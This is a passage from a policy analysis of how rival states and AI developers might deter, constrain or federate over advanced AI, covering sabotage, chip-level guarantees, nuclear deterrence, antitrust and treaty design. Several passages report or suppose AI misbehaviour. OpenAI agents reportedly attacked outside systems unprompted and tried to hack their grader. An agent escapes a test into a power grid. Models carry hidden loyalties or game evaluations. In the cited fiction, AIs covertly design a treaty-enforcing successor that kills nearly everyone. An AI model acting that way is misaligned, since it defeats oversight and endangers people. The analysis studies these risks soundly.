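A leader could approach this point by small steps, none of which seems worth a war. If the share of code changes that need a person fell from Google DeepMind's figure of 88 per cent to 60, then 30, then 5, it would be hard to name the percentage at which another government should attack, even if it somehow knew the figure. MIRI adds that even a developer can't reliably predict what its next model will be able to do, and that later training and better tools can extend a model's abilities after its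 first tests.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. However, a blackout is immediately obvious, so an attacker has to worry about retaliation even if the threshold is vague. A gradual rise in automation includes no comparable event. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that states could use milder acts of sabotage to show a rival that it has gone too far.

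The two sides also disagree about how long a recursion would take. MIRI takes seriously the possibility that it would finish before anyone could respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months to years. In the worked example, both could be right, because the acceleration lasts two years but the gap widens mostly in the final few months. MIRI would set the limit much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Outsiders could monitor that limit more easily, but governments would have to give up many useful applications of AI to stay below it.

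### Would sabotage be enough?

AI projects are currently easy targets. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that training a leading model takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres that give off too much heat to be built underground easily. Many laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

MIRI accepts that sabotage could slow a project but doubts that it could stop one. Developers who discover a corrupted training run can return to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, but both projects continued at a slower pace.

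The trailing bloc may only need to delay the leader. In the worked example, a six-month interruption would erase the leader's advantage. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, similarly counts the theft of a model as sabotage because it narrows the gap. But the leader can sabotage its rival in return, and the gap may widen if the leader is better at sabotage or has more data centres to spare.

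Deterring a project is harder than delaying it. The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a government loses about as much by giving up a project as by having a rival destroy it. In a simple example, giving up is worth 0 to the government and success is worth 100, while sabotage is worth less than 0 because it does some harm beyond the loss of the project.

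| Extra loss if sabotage succeeds | Chance of sabotage needed to deter the project |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 20 | 83% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 300 | 25% |

If sabotage would destroy only the project, a government that cares about the average result should attempt the project even when it expects to fail 19 times out of 20. A threat that probably won't stop the project can deter the government only by adding punishment, such as attacks on other industries or military bases. MIRI warns that adding punishment makes MAIM much more dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that sabotage can be useful without deterring anyone, because a government determined to continue must spend money on protection, which will reveal its intentions.

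### Keeping an attack limited

MAIM's supporters want governments to start with covert sabotage and escalate to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks, only if the project continues. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. These precautions would probably help, but the country attacked also decides how far the conflict goes, and Wildeford and Delaney note that a 2018 American nuclear policy document left open the option of answering a severe cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A Chinese government might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, in which case its threat of sabotage would not be believable.

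A state that can't sabotage or steal from a leading AI project may be more dangerous than one that can. Hendrycks and Khoja give the example of Russia, which has a weak AI industry and might start a preventive war if it lost hope of doing either. They regard a bid for total dominance as an act of war, and sabotaging it as self-defence. Nozick's principle would support this view only if the growth of the rival's AI were part of a plan to do wrong.

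In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) expect any such standoff to be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms will keep reducing the resources a dangerous project needs, and smaller projects are harder to find and attack. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) similarly warns that AI could transform the situation within weeks or months, whereas the Cold War rivals had a long time to develop doctrines and contacts between their armed forces.

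Some researchers would rather protect AI projects than keep them vulnerable. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient, and Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint. A July 2026 RAND paper adds that a country that loses the race to advanced AI could pull ahead later if it copes better with accidents and disruption. These proposals suit a world in which the first country to reach advanced AI gains a large but temporary advantage. If that country can overrule everyone else, resilience may come too late. Resilience would also make MAIM harder to operate, because rivals can't threaten a data centre that can survive their attacks.

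### Guarantees built into AI chips

MAIM is meant to make dominance too risky to attempt. Governments could instead try to make promises of restraint hard to break. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers what the United States might do to reassure other countries, including writing respect for their sovereignty into the rules that govern its AI models. Other countries would have to trust that the rules were genuine and that the United States wouldn't change them once it was ahead.

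*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware that would let AI developers prove they had kept a promise. A sealed enclosure would hold the AI chip and a second chip, the guarantee processor, which would check everything entering or leaving. This processor could sign statements about what the AI chip had done, and the processors in a data centre could combine their statements. A developer could then prove that it had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation without revealing the exact amount or anything else about the model. If somebody opened the enclosure, the device would wipe its secret key and could also destroy the AI chip.

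In the simplest version, the processor only reports, and governments respond to violations as they choose. In a stricter version, it enforces rules. It might, for example, block the training of any model above a certain size that had not passed safety tests. The chips would accept new rules only if all or a large majority of the participating states had signed them, so the strongest member could not rewrite the rules on its own after pulling ahead. The chips could also require a signed update every few months and stop working without one.

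Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe how blocs could use such chips to make balance-of-power guarantees, which would keep one state from getting too far ahead. States could limit the compute used for a single model, limit their total compute, or share access to their best models. Each bloc could also have a veto over the other's largest training runs, or over the licences that its chips need to keep running. Aarne and Petrie call this a less explosive version of MAIM, since the trailing bloc could stop a dangerous project without a cyberattack or a missile.

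A limit on the size of each model would not be enough by itself to keep the blocs in balance. Algorithms would continue to improve, and the bloc with more chips could run more AI researchers to improve them. A limit on total compute would deal with this better, but the leading bloc would have to give up more.

Sovereignty guarantees would let the leader keep its advantage but forbid it from using that advantage to threaten others. The leader might promise not to develop technology that could disable another country's nuclear weapons, or not to deploy new offensive weapons. Leading states would prefer this kind of promise. A trailing state should be wary of it, because nobody can list in advance every invention that might threaten a nuclear force, and by the time an unlisted one appeared, the trailing state would have much less bargaining power.

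The history of nuclear arms control suggests that trailing powers notice such differences. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports the view that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only later, when each superpower was vulnerable to the other.

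Even if both blocs liked an agreement, either might be tempted to leave it. Petrie and colleagues find that an agreement could be stable if defecting gives at most a 75 per cent chance of winning, uncontrolled development carries at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and victory is not worth much more than about 1.5 times as much as the agreement. To see roughly why, let the agreement be worth 1, victory 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe 0. Defecting is then worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, so a government would be almost indifferent between defecting and staying. If slow detection raised the defector's chance of winning to 90 per cent, defecting would be worth about 1.2. If the chance of winning stayed at 75 per cent but governments thought the risk of catastrophe was 30 per cent, defecting would be worth only about 0.8.

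### What nobody had built

In April 2025 Petrie and colleagues described flexible hardware guarantees as technically ambitious and probably several years from a very high standard of security. Some parts already existed in commercial processors, which could encrypt data and prove facts about their own configuration, but these functions did not yet cover work spread over several AI chips. There was no complete guarantee system and no enclosure that rival states had agreed to trust. Researchers also lacked tests that could reveal a model's abilities even if its developer had trained it to perform badly.

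A distrustful bloc would have to believe that the other side had hidden no weakness in the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest passing all data through two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, which would shut the device down if their outputs differed. Each bloc could also build one of two nested enclosures. They suggest this might raise the added cost from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's price.

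Inspectors would also have to check the factories. If they examined one finished device in a thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices, and a 95 per cent chance if there were 3,000. They would therefore probably notice an attempt to equip a large secret data centre, but they would almost certainly miss a single compromised device, which might be enough to copy a powerful model out of the system.

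Two separate chip industries make this harder. A state that can produce its own chips can gradually leave the agreement by making new ones without guarantee processors. Building enough chips to matter takes time, so the other states would have some warning, but only if they could inspect or spy on its factories. American export controls encourage China to develop its own chip industry. They may slow the trailing bloc, but they also reduce the share of the world's chips that a common system could cover.

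### Would nuclear weapons protect the trailing bloc?

A bloc far behind in AI might still be able to destroy its rival's cities with nuclear weapons. The rival would then have little to gain from trying to conquer it, which would limit how much the weaker bloc could lose by falling behind. Similarly, Powell found that no shift in power is large enough to cause a war that would destroy half of all future benefits.

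To remove that protection, the leader would have to destroy or disable nearly every weapon at once. If the trailing bloc has 300 warheads and a surprise attack destroys 95 per cent of them, 15 survive. If the leader's defences have a 90 per cent chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one gets through is still 79 per cent. To reduce that chance to 5 per cent, the defences would need to be 99.7 per cent reliable. Even if the first attack destroyed 99 per cent of the warheads, leaving three, the defences would need to be about 98 per cent reliable to meet the same target.

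Some analysts worry that superintelligent AI could undermine nuclear deterrence by finding submarines and mobile launchers or by designing a missile defence without gaps. Rendall and colleagues report that Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Delaney agrees that undermining deterrence would be very difficult. Governments can keep the computers that control nuclear weapons disconnected from all outside networks, and a more speculative attack, such as using tiny drones to block missile launchers, would probably leave dozens of warheads usable.

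The calculation assumes that each warhead survives or fails independently, which might be wrong, because a single flaw in the system that transmits launch orders could disable the whole force. But a flaw in the leader's defences could also let every missile through, and the leader could never fully test its plan before risking its cities on it. Nuclear retaliation would stop protecting the trailing bloc only if the leader had better sensors, either fast and accurate weapons or a way to block launch orders, nearly perfect defences, and great confidence in all of them. The leader would also need to finish before its rival noticed and built more warheads or decoys. Doubling the force to 600 warheads, for example, would leave 30 survivors instead of 15.

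This protection is real but narrow. A nuclear threat is much more believable when a country faces invasion or destruction than when it is losing export markets, influence or the loyalty of its partners. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "subnuclear dominance" for superiority in everything short of nuclear war. A bloc with this superiority could win over its rival's members with better AI, defeat its rival's cyberattacks and outproduce its rival's industries without giving it a good reason to launch a missile.

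Most members of the two AI blocs have no nuclear weapons. Aarne and Petrie note that a guarantee for nuclear deterrents would also cover countries under another state's "nuclear umbrella", but that protection depends on whether the ally would risk its own cities for them. China has not promised nuclear protection to the other members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. If the United States gained a large lead, China could therefore remain independent but lose nearly all the other members of its bloc.

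The trailing power might also act before its nuclear deterrent failed. Rendall and colleagues point out that fear of a disarming strike can make governments quick to fire in a crisis, even if the fear is unjustified. A government that expects its deterrent to become useless in two years has its greatest bargaining power now, and may threaten war to make the leading power slow down.

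## Could AI developers or states form a federation?

A federation could spare rival AI powers the sabotage and arms-building that a balance of power between them encourages. In Nozick's third case, the agencies need a shared judge, agreement on which disputes the judge may decide, decisions that bind the loser, and a penalty for members that refuse to comply. By December 2026, the leading American developers were sharing some information and had made voluntary promises to their government, and the American and Chinese governments had begun talking about AI. None of these arrangements had a judge whose decisions bound the members.

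### What developers share with one another

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. The forum's *Our mission* describes it as a non-profit organisation that works on safety standards and research. Its members fund it through fees, and their representatives sit on the board that oversees it.

In March 2025 members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information about flaws in models, such as prompts that get around safeguards (jailbreaks); attempts to steal or tamper with models; and dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon (the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). By February 2026 they had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and planned to try sharing information with developers outside the Forum (the Forum's *Progress Update*). In April three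 of the founders said they would also use the Forum to share information about Chinese industrial espionage (FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026)).

Sharing of this kind can be self-enforcing. A company loses little by warning a competitor about a flaw, the competitor may return the favour, and a disaster at one company would hurt the others. But the agreement is voluntary, and a company has much less reason to reveal something that gives it a commercial lead. In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum distinguished this informal exchange from incident reporting, in which a developer formally notifies someone that something has gone wrong.

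To join the Forum, an applicant must show that it can build or deploy frontier models, publicly acknowledge that they pose risks, and provide evidence that its safety reviews may delay or suspend a model's release (Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*). It must also commit to three years of financial support. Existing members could use these conditions to keep out a competitor, but exclusion would do the competitor little harm, because a developer can sell its models without belonging to the Forum. For the same reason, the threat of expulsion could hardly make a member accept a decision against its interests.

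### Six promises to one president

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page text provides for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. The text also mentions possible future laws or regulations.

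The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. By then, each company will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the promises remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

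The auditors might find serious problems, but they aren't a shared court. Each company hires its own auditor, so the six auditors could apply different standards, and an auditor that wants to keep its client has some reason to be lenient. The companies also made their promises to the president rather than to one another. If one of them hired no auditor, the other five would have no procedure for complaining and no penalty to impose.

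The task force comes closest to a common authority. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, were to lead it. The administration can threaten a disobedient company with new rules, lost contracts or public criticism, but outsiders can't easily tell what it would count as disobedience. In September, a coalition of AI policy advocates objected to the secrecy of a separate, voluntary federal framework for reviewing frontier models and asked the president to publish it (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)).

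### Why an agreement to slow down needs a penalty

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

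In a simple game that illustrates their point, two developers each choose whether to slow down or race. Each cell lists the first developer's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second slows down | Second races |
|---|---|---|
| First slows down | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| First races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each developer gains 1 by racing whatever the other does, so both race and each gets 2 instead of 3. In the confrontation game between Able and Baker, an arbitrator with no power could prevent a fight because the side it ruled against preferred backing down to fighting a rival that would stand firm. Here, a developer told to slow down would still do better by racing. To deter it, the expected penalty for racing must be more than 1, so if inspectors catch only half of those who race, the actual penalty must be more than 2.

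Each developer could penalize the other for racing now by racing in every later round, just as protective agencies can penalize each other in future dealings. But this threat would not deter a developer that expected to win so large a lead that later rounds wouldn't matter, and that is when slowing down would be most valuable.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Developers would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. One of his reasons was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems without being told to. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei wrote that the second would need government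 help because the law made some kinds of coordination difficult.

In his November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned these ideas into an outline for legislation. He calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI may improve itself, and government power to block risky training. A developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

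Suppose a developer would otherwise produce a new generation every six months. If the wait stretched that to eight or nine months, the developer would produce about three generations in two years instead of four. A rival six months behind that did not wait would catch up after two or three generations. The rule would therefore have to cover every developer close behind, including Chinese ones, or something else would have to slow them down. This is partly why Amodei wants to keep export controls on chips.

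David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Capture means that an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it, usually to keep competitors out. The danger is real, because an audit costing $20 million would take 0.05 per cent of annual revenue from a company that earns $40 billion, but 20 per cent from one that earns $100 million. Karpf (2026) adds in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it.

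Yet parts of the plan would make little sense as protection for Anthropic. In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei says states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that complying with the new rules should not protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. A company writing rules for its own benefit would probably ask for the opposite on both points. Congress could also exempt small developers from the most expensive duties. The charge is a good reason to examine who writes the rules and who pays for them, but not to reject rules altogether.

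### What antitrust law forbids

Developers can't simply sign a pact to slow down and enforce it themselves. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act (1890) prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are most suspicious of those between direct competitors. Each company may decide on its own to release models more slowly, but if several agree to do so, customers lose the improvements that competition would have brought.

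Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business on this ground on 18 September 2026. They argue that Amodei's September essay was an offer and that the other companies' leaders accepted it by responding favourably in public (Stan 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They want an injunction and treble damages (three times the loss they can prove). Their evidence is almost entirely public statements and press reports. Praise for an essay is weak evidence of an agreement, but OpenAI's policy chief had also confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

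The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own, and argue that competition will reward responsible developers. This may be true where customers care about safety and can judge it. But in the game above, a developer that slows down alone gets 1, the worst payoff. If much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on people who never bought it, customers have too little reason to reward the developer enough to offset that low payoff.

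A court may strike down an agreement even if there is a good safety argument for it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected the defence because Congress had already chosen competition, and engineers who thought it harmful had to ask Congress to change the law.

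An older case concerned an arrangement much like Nozick's third outcome. In the 1930s American dress designers formed the Fashion Originators' Guild to stop other manufacturers from copying their designs. Members refused to sell to shops that stocked copies. The guild inspected shops, ran a tribunal to decide what counted as a copy, allowed appeals, and fined members that broke its rules. In 1941 the Supreme Court held that the Federal Trade Commission could suppress the scheme, and described the guild as an "extra-governmental agency". The court thought it irrelevant that copying might be illegal, because competitors had no right to combine to punish it themselves.

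The more a pact between developers resembled a federation, the more legal trouble it would probably face. The Frontier Model Forum can share warnings about flaws partly because it doesn't tell members how fast to work or punish those that disobey. If it gained a court that could order a boycott of a reckless developer, it would have the kind of power the Supreme Court objected to in the dress designers' guild. Cowen's worry about protection agencies explains the objection, since a network strong enough to punish reckless members may also be able to punish a newcomer with a better product.

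The companies could ask Congress for an exemption from antitrust law. Amodei had suggested a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, and OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the work could start without one, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The Trump administration called a request for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown "moat-digging" (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, now a vice chair of the task force that oversees the White House accord, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and freedom from antitrust law (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Outside the government, Hanley and Rao called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*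 (2026).

The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law lets developers do more joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. Under the Defense Production Act, for example, the government can sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and give companies that follow them a defence against antitrust suits. But officials have to approve and supervise these agreements, so the state decides how far developers can act together under them.

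### Why developers answer to states

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how far a single developer can resist its government. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that discourages military suppliers from relying on its products.

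Anthropic could fight the designation only in court. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld it two to one, and in October the company asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). In August, however, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

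One of the two courts ruled for Anthropic, but both belonged to the state it was challenging, and it had no private army or rival tribunal to turn to if it lost. An agency in Nozick's state of nature can reject another agency's verdict and defend its client by force, whereas Anthropic could only appeal, change its terms or give up the business.

The government treated control over a model as a kind of power, arguing that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models made the company a security risk. The appeals court's majority accepted this argument. A developer whose software ran an army's planning or a country's payments could do great damage by switching it off or changing how it worked. This power is greatest before the government has found another supplier or taken over the system, and a government that expects a threat can prepare for it.

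Developers would have more influence if all of them demanded the same terms, because the Pentagon could not turn to a competitor. Antitrust law might stop this too. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused to defend poor clients until the city raised their fees. The companies might persuade a court to treat a refusal to assist with mass surveillance differently, because it is a more political cause, but they would again depend on a state's judges for permission to unite.

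A federation of developers with real powers would therefore most likely be a regulated industry. American stockbrokers already have something similar in the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for brokers, inspects their work, and can fine or expel them. Most firms that sell securities to the public have to belong. FINRA supplies a judge, binding decisions and a penalty, but it works under federal law, and a broker can appeal its disciplinary rulings to a government commission and then to the federal courts.

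A similar body for AI could order a developer to delay a dangerous model and fine it for refusing. Its members might run it well and know more about the technology than government officials do. But US courts would have the final say, and the body's authority would end at the US border unless other governments adopted the same rules. Only sovereign states could form a system with no authority above it.

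### How Intelsat shared out its votes

In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar consider an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Earlier writers had often compared such a project to the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, or to CERN, the European physics laboratory. MacAskill and Hadshar think Intelsat, the international satellite communications organization, is a neglected alternative that fits AGI because people would use it mainly for commercial purposes, rather than for war or pure research.

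The United States and its partners created Intelsat in 1964 to own and run a worldwide system of communications satellites. The United States had by far the best technology, but it needed other countries to build ground stations, carry the traffic and help pay. Its partners got access to a system they could not yet have built alone. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that both sides did better than they would have if the United States had acted by itself.

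Countries voted in proportion to their financial shares. The United States began with 61 per cent, Western Europe with 30.5, and Canada, Japan and Australia with 8.5 between them. For important decisions, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's share by at least 12.5 points, so a proposal needed 73.5 per cent.

| Members in favour | Share of votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 61% | Fails |
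| United States, Canada, Japan and Australia | 69.5% | Fails |
| United States, Britain (8.4%) and France (6.1%) | 75.5% | Passes |
| Everyone except the United States | 39% | Fails |

The United States could block any important decision but could not impose one without some European support. The Western Europeans could also block one if they all voted together. Countries that joined later could receive up to 17 per cent of the shares in total, which would reduce everyone else's share in proportion. At most, this would cut the American share from 61 per cent to 50.6 per cent (83 per cent of 61), so the United States was sure to keep a majority under these temporary rules.

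Permanent rules came into force in 1973 and weakened the American position considerably. A member's share now depended on how much it used the system, and no governor on the board could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes. A substantial decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two thirds of the votes, or all but at most three governors, however many votes they held.

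The United States, the strongest member, had accepted rules under which the other members could outvote it. Suppose the board had 25 governors and the United States held the full 40 per cent of the votes. The others' 60 per cent would fall short of a two-thirds majority, but any 22 governors could pass a decision whatever their share of the votes. The United States would therefore need three allies to block a decision. To pass its own proposal, it would need at least three other governors who together held at least 26.7 per cent of the votes.

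Intelsat also met Nozick's other conditions fairly well. Members could take legal disputes to an arbitration tribunal whose rulings were binding, and the assembly of member governments could treat a country that broke its obligations as having withdrawn. The treaty limited this authority to the satellite system. Governments that wanted separate satellites for international traffic had to consult Intelsat first, but its findings were only recommendations.

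The United States, the strongest member, could also put pressure on its partners because it supplied the rockets. When France and West Germany built a satellite called Symphonie, the Americans would launch it only if the Europeans did not use it commercially. The Europeans accepted, and the satellite went up in 1974. Control over launches gave the United States this leverage for only a few years, because the experience strengthened support in Europe for an independent rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979.

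### Would the model work for AI?

A joint AI project modeled on Intelsat could give American allies a vote on how its models are tested and who can use them, in exchange for money, electricity and the chipmaking equipment they produce. The United States might accept this arrangement because a joint project could move faster, reach more customers and give its allies less reason to build a rival.

However, AGI would be far more dangerous to share than satellites. A satellite in 1964 could carry telephone calls but could not help its owner build a better satellite or defeat another country. If the United States left an AI project with a copy of its best model and most of the data centres, it might soon no longer need the other members. As with any court shared by protective agencies, members would comply only while the strongest could not do better by fighting or leaving, and voting rights alone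 cannot ensure this.

It might help to encrypt the project's models and divide the key among several countries, so that none could run a model alone, and to spread the data centres among members. If the United States hosted 80 per cent of the computing power, it would keep most of the capacity after a split, whereas if it hosted 40 per cent, a former partner with 30 per cent might still be able to compete. But American voters and companies would have to accept sending much of their most valuable equipment abroad. Engineers who had worked on the project could also rebuild part of it from memory.

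The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and established its own organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. The Cold War blocs kept separate satellite systems, although China joined Intelsat in 1977. An American-led AI project would probably also start as a federation within one bloc. It might reduce rivalry among the United States and its allies while increasing China's fear of falling behind.

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis (2023) propose a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban all other development of advanced AI, but companies could continue to build narrow systems for particular tasks. The consortium would put safety first, keep its work highly secure and share the benefits among its members.

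The ban would end the race between members and leave inspectors only one project to supervise. But the members would need to find and stop secret projects in every country, including those that never signed. If the United States and China both joined, they could probably put enormous pressure on everyone else. If either stayed out, enforcing the ban against it could mean war. Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately do not address whether the ban is politically feasible.

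Governments in this consortium would keep their armies and their votes, but a single institution would control the most capable AI, so the consortium would no longer be a federation of separate AI powers. Whether power stayed divided would depend on whether the members could still overrule the consortium once it had AI systems far better than their own.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

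The American government was reluctant to create any global authority. At an AI summit in India in February 2026, its delegation rejected global governance and promoted national "AI sovereignty" (White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026)). Later that year, all the G20 countries, including China and Russia, endorsed the non-binding Carolina Principles, which encourage governments not to create new regulators for AI.

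Washington was more willing to deal with Beijing directly. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. China said the countries should keep AI under human control.

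The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, added that the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had reached a narrower understanding that people, rather than AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the 2024 understanding in their public accounts, so each could at least quote the other's words later.

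An incident channel could still prevent a disaster. If an American company's AI agent broke out of a test and entered a Chinese power company's computers, Chinese officials would have to decide quickly whether their country was under attack. American officials could use the channel to explain what had happened and how to stop the agent.

But an attacker would make the same call. Suppose nine out of ten such intrusions are accidents. If Washington always calls to say that the intrusion was an accident, Beijing learns nothing from the call, and the chance that it was an attack is still 10 per cent. If Washington also has to hand over technical records, and could fake convincing ones for only half of its attacks, that chance falls to about 5 per cent once the records check out. The channel would be much more useful if engineers on both sides agreed in advance which records to exchange.

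Such a dialogue has no judge, binding rulings or penalties. It resembles the early contact between two protective agencies that have realized how much they would lose by fighting. The talks might eventually produce rules on jurisdiction, such as requiring each government to stop attacks by AI agents operating from its territory. Such rules would be the easiest part of Nozick's third case for the two governments to adopt, because neither would have to accept a foreign judge.

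### An AI built to enforce a treaty

If neither government trusts the other or any third country to judge their disputes, they might build an AI together to do it. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen and colleagues described such a plan in *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in April 2025. In one of its two endings, the United States and China each have a superintelligent AI and are close to war. The two AIs help negotiate a peace deal under which both countries will replace them with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1.

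Consensus-1 is supposed to value the well-being of both nations. Inspectors visit data centres, and representatives of each country watch the other replace its old chips with tamper-evident ones that run the new system. This seems to solve the commitment problem, because neither government can later order the AI to break the treaty. But the two older AIs, which have secretly been pursuing their own goals, design Consensus-1 to serve themselves, and it eventually kills nearly everyone.

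The scenario is fiction, not evidence that such a treaty would end this way. But it illustrates the main difficulty, which is that the treaty depends on what the AI will do in situations nobody has tested. Each government would fear that the other had trained the AI to be secretly loyal to it. If the AI favoured one side only after seeing a signal that occurs in one of every million possible tests, ten thousand random tests would have about a 1 per cent chance of exposing that loyalty.

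The AI might also behave well in tests because it recognised them. In the incident that alarmed Amodei, OpenAI's agents tried to hack the system that graded their performance. A government would have good reason to ask whether a far more capable AI had passed its tests honestly. The government could use its own best AI to check the new one, but then it would have to trust that AI as well.

Even moderate doubts could prevent an agreement. Suppose a government values a working treaty at 1, continued rivalry at 0.6, and rule by a disloyal AI at 0. If it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival has planted a hidden loyalty in the AI, and an independent 25 per cent chance that the AI has goals of its own, the treaty is worth 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6, the same as continued rivalry. Any further doubt would lead it to refuse, and both governments have to be confident enough at the same time.

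The governments could limit the danger by giving the AI less to do. It might read data centre records and report violations, while people decided how to respond. Like the hardware guarantees that other researchers have proposed for AI chips, this would make cheating easier to detect without giving the system any weapons. The governments could check many of its reports against other evidence. But a strong country could ignore a report as easily as it can ignore the World Trade Organization's rulings.

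Alternatively, each country could build an AI judge, with penalties imposed only if both judges agree. A judge that secretly favoured its maker could then block any penalty against that country, so neither country would have much to fear from breaking the treaty. If one judge's verdict were enough to impose a penalty, a biased judge could punish an innocent rival. Having two judges therefore brings back the original problem of two agencies reaching different verdicts.

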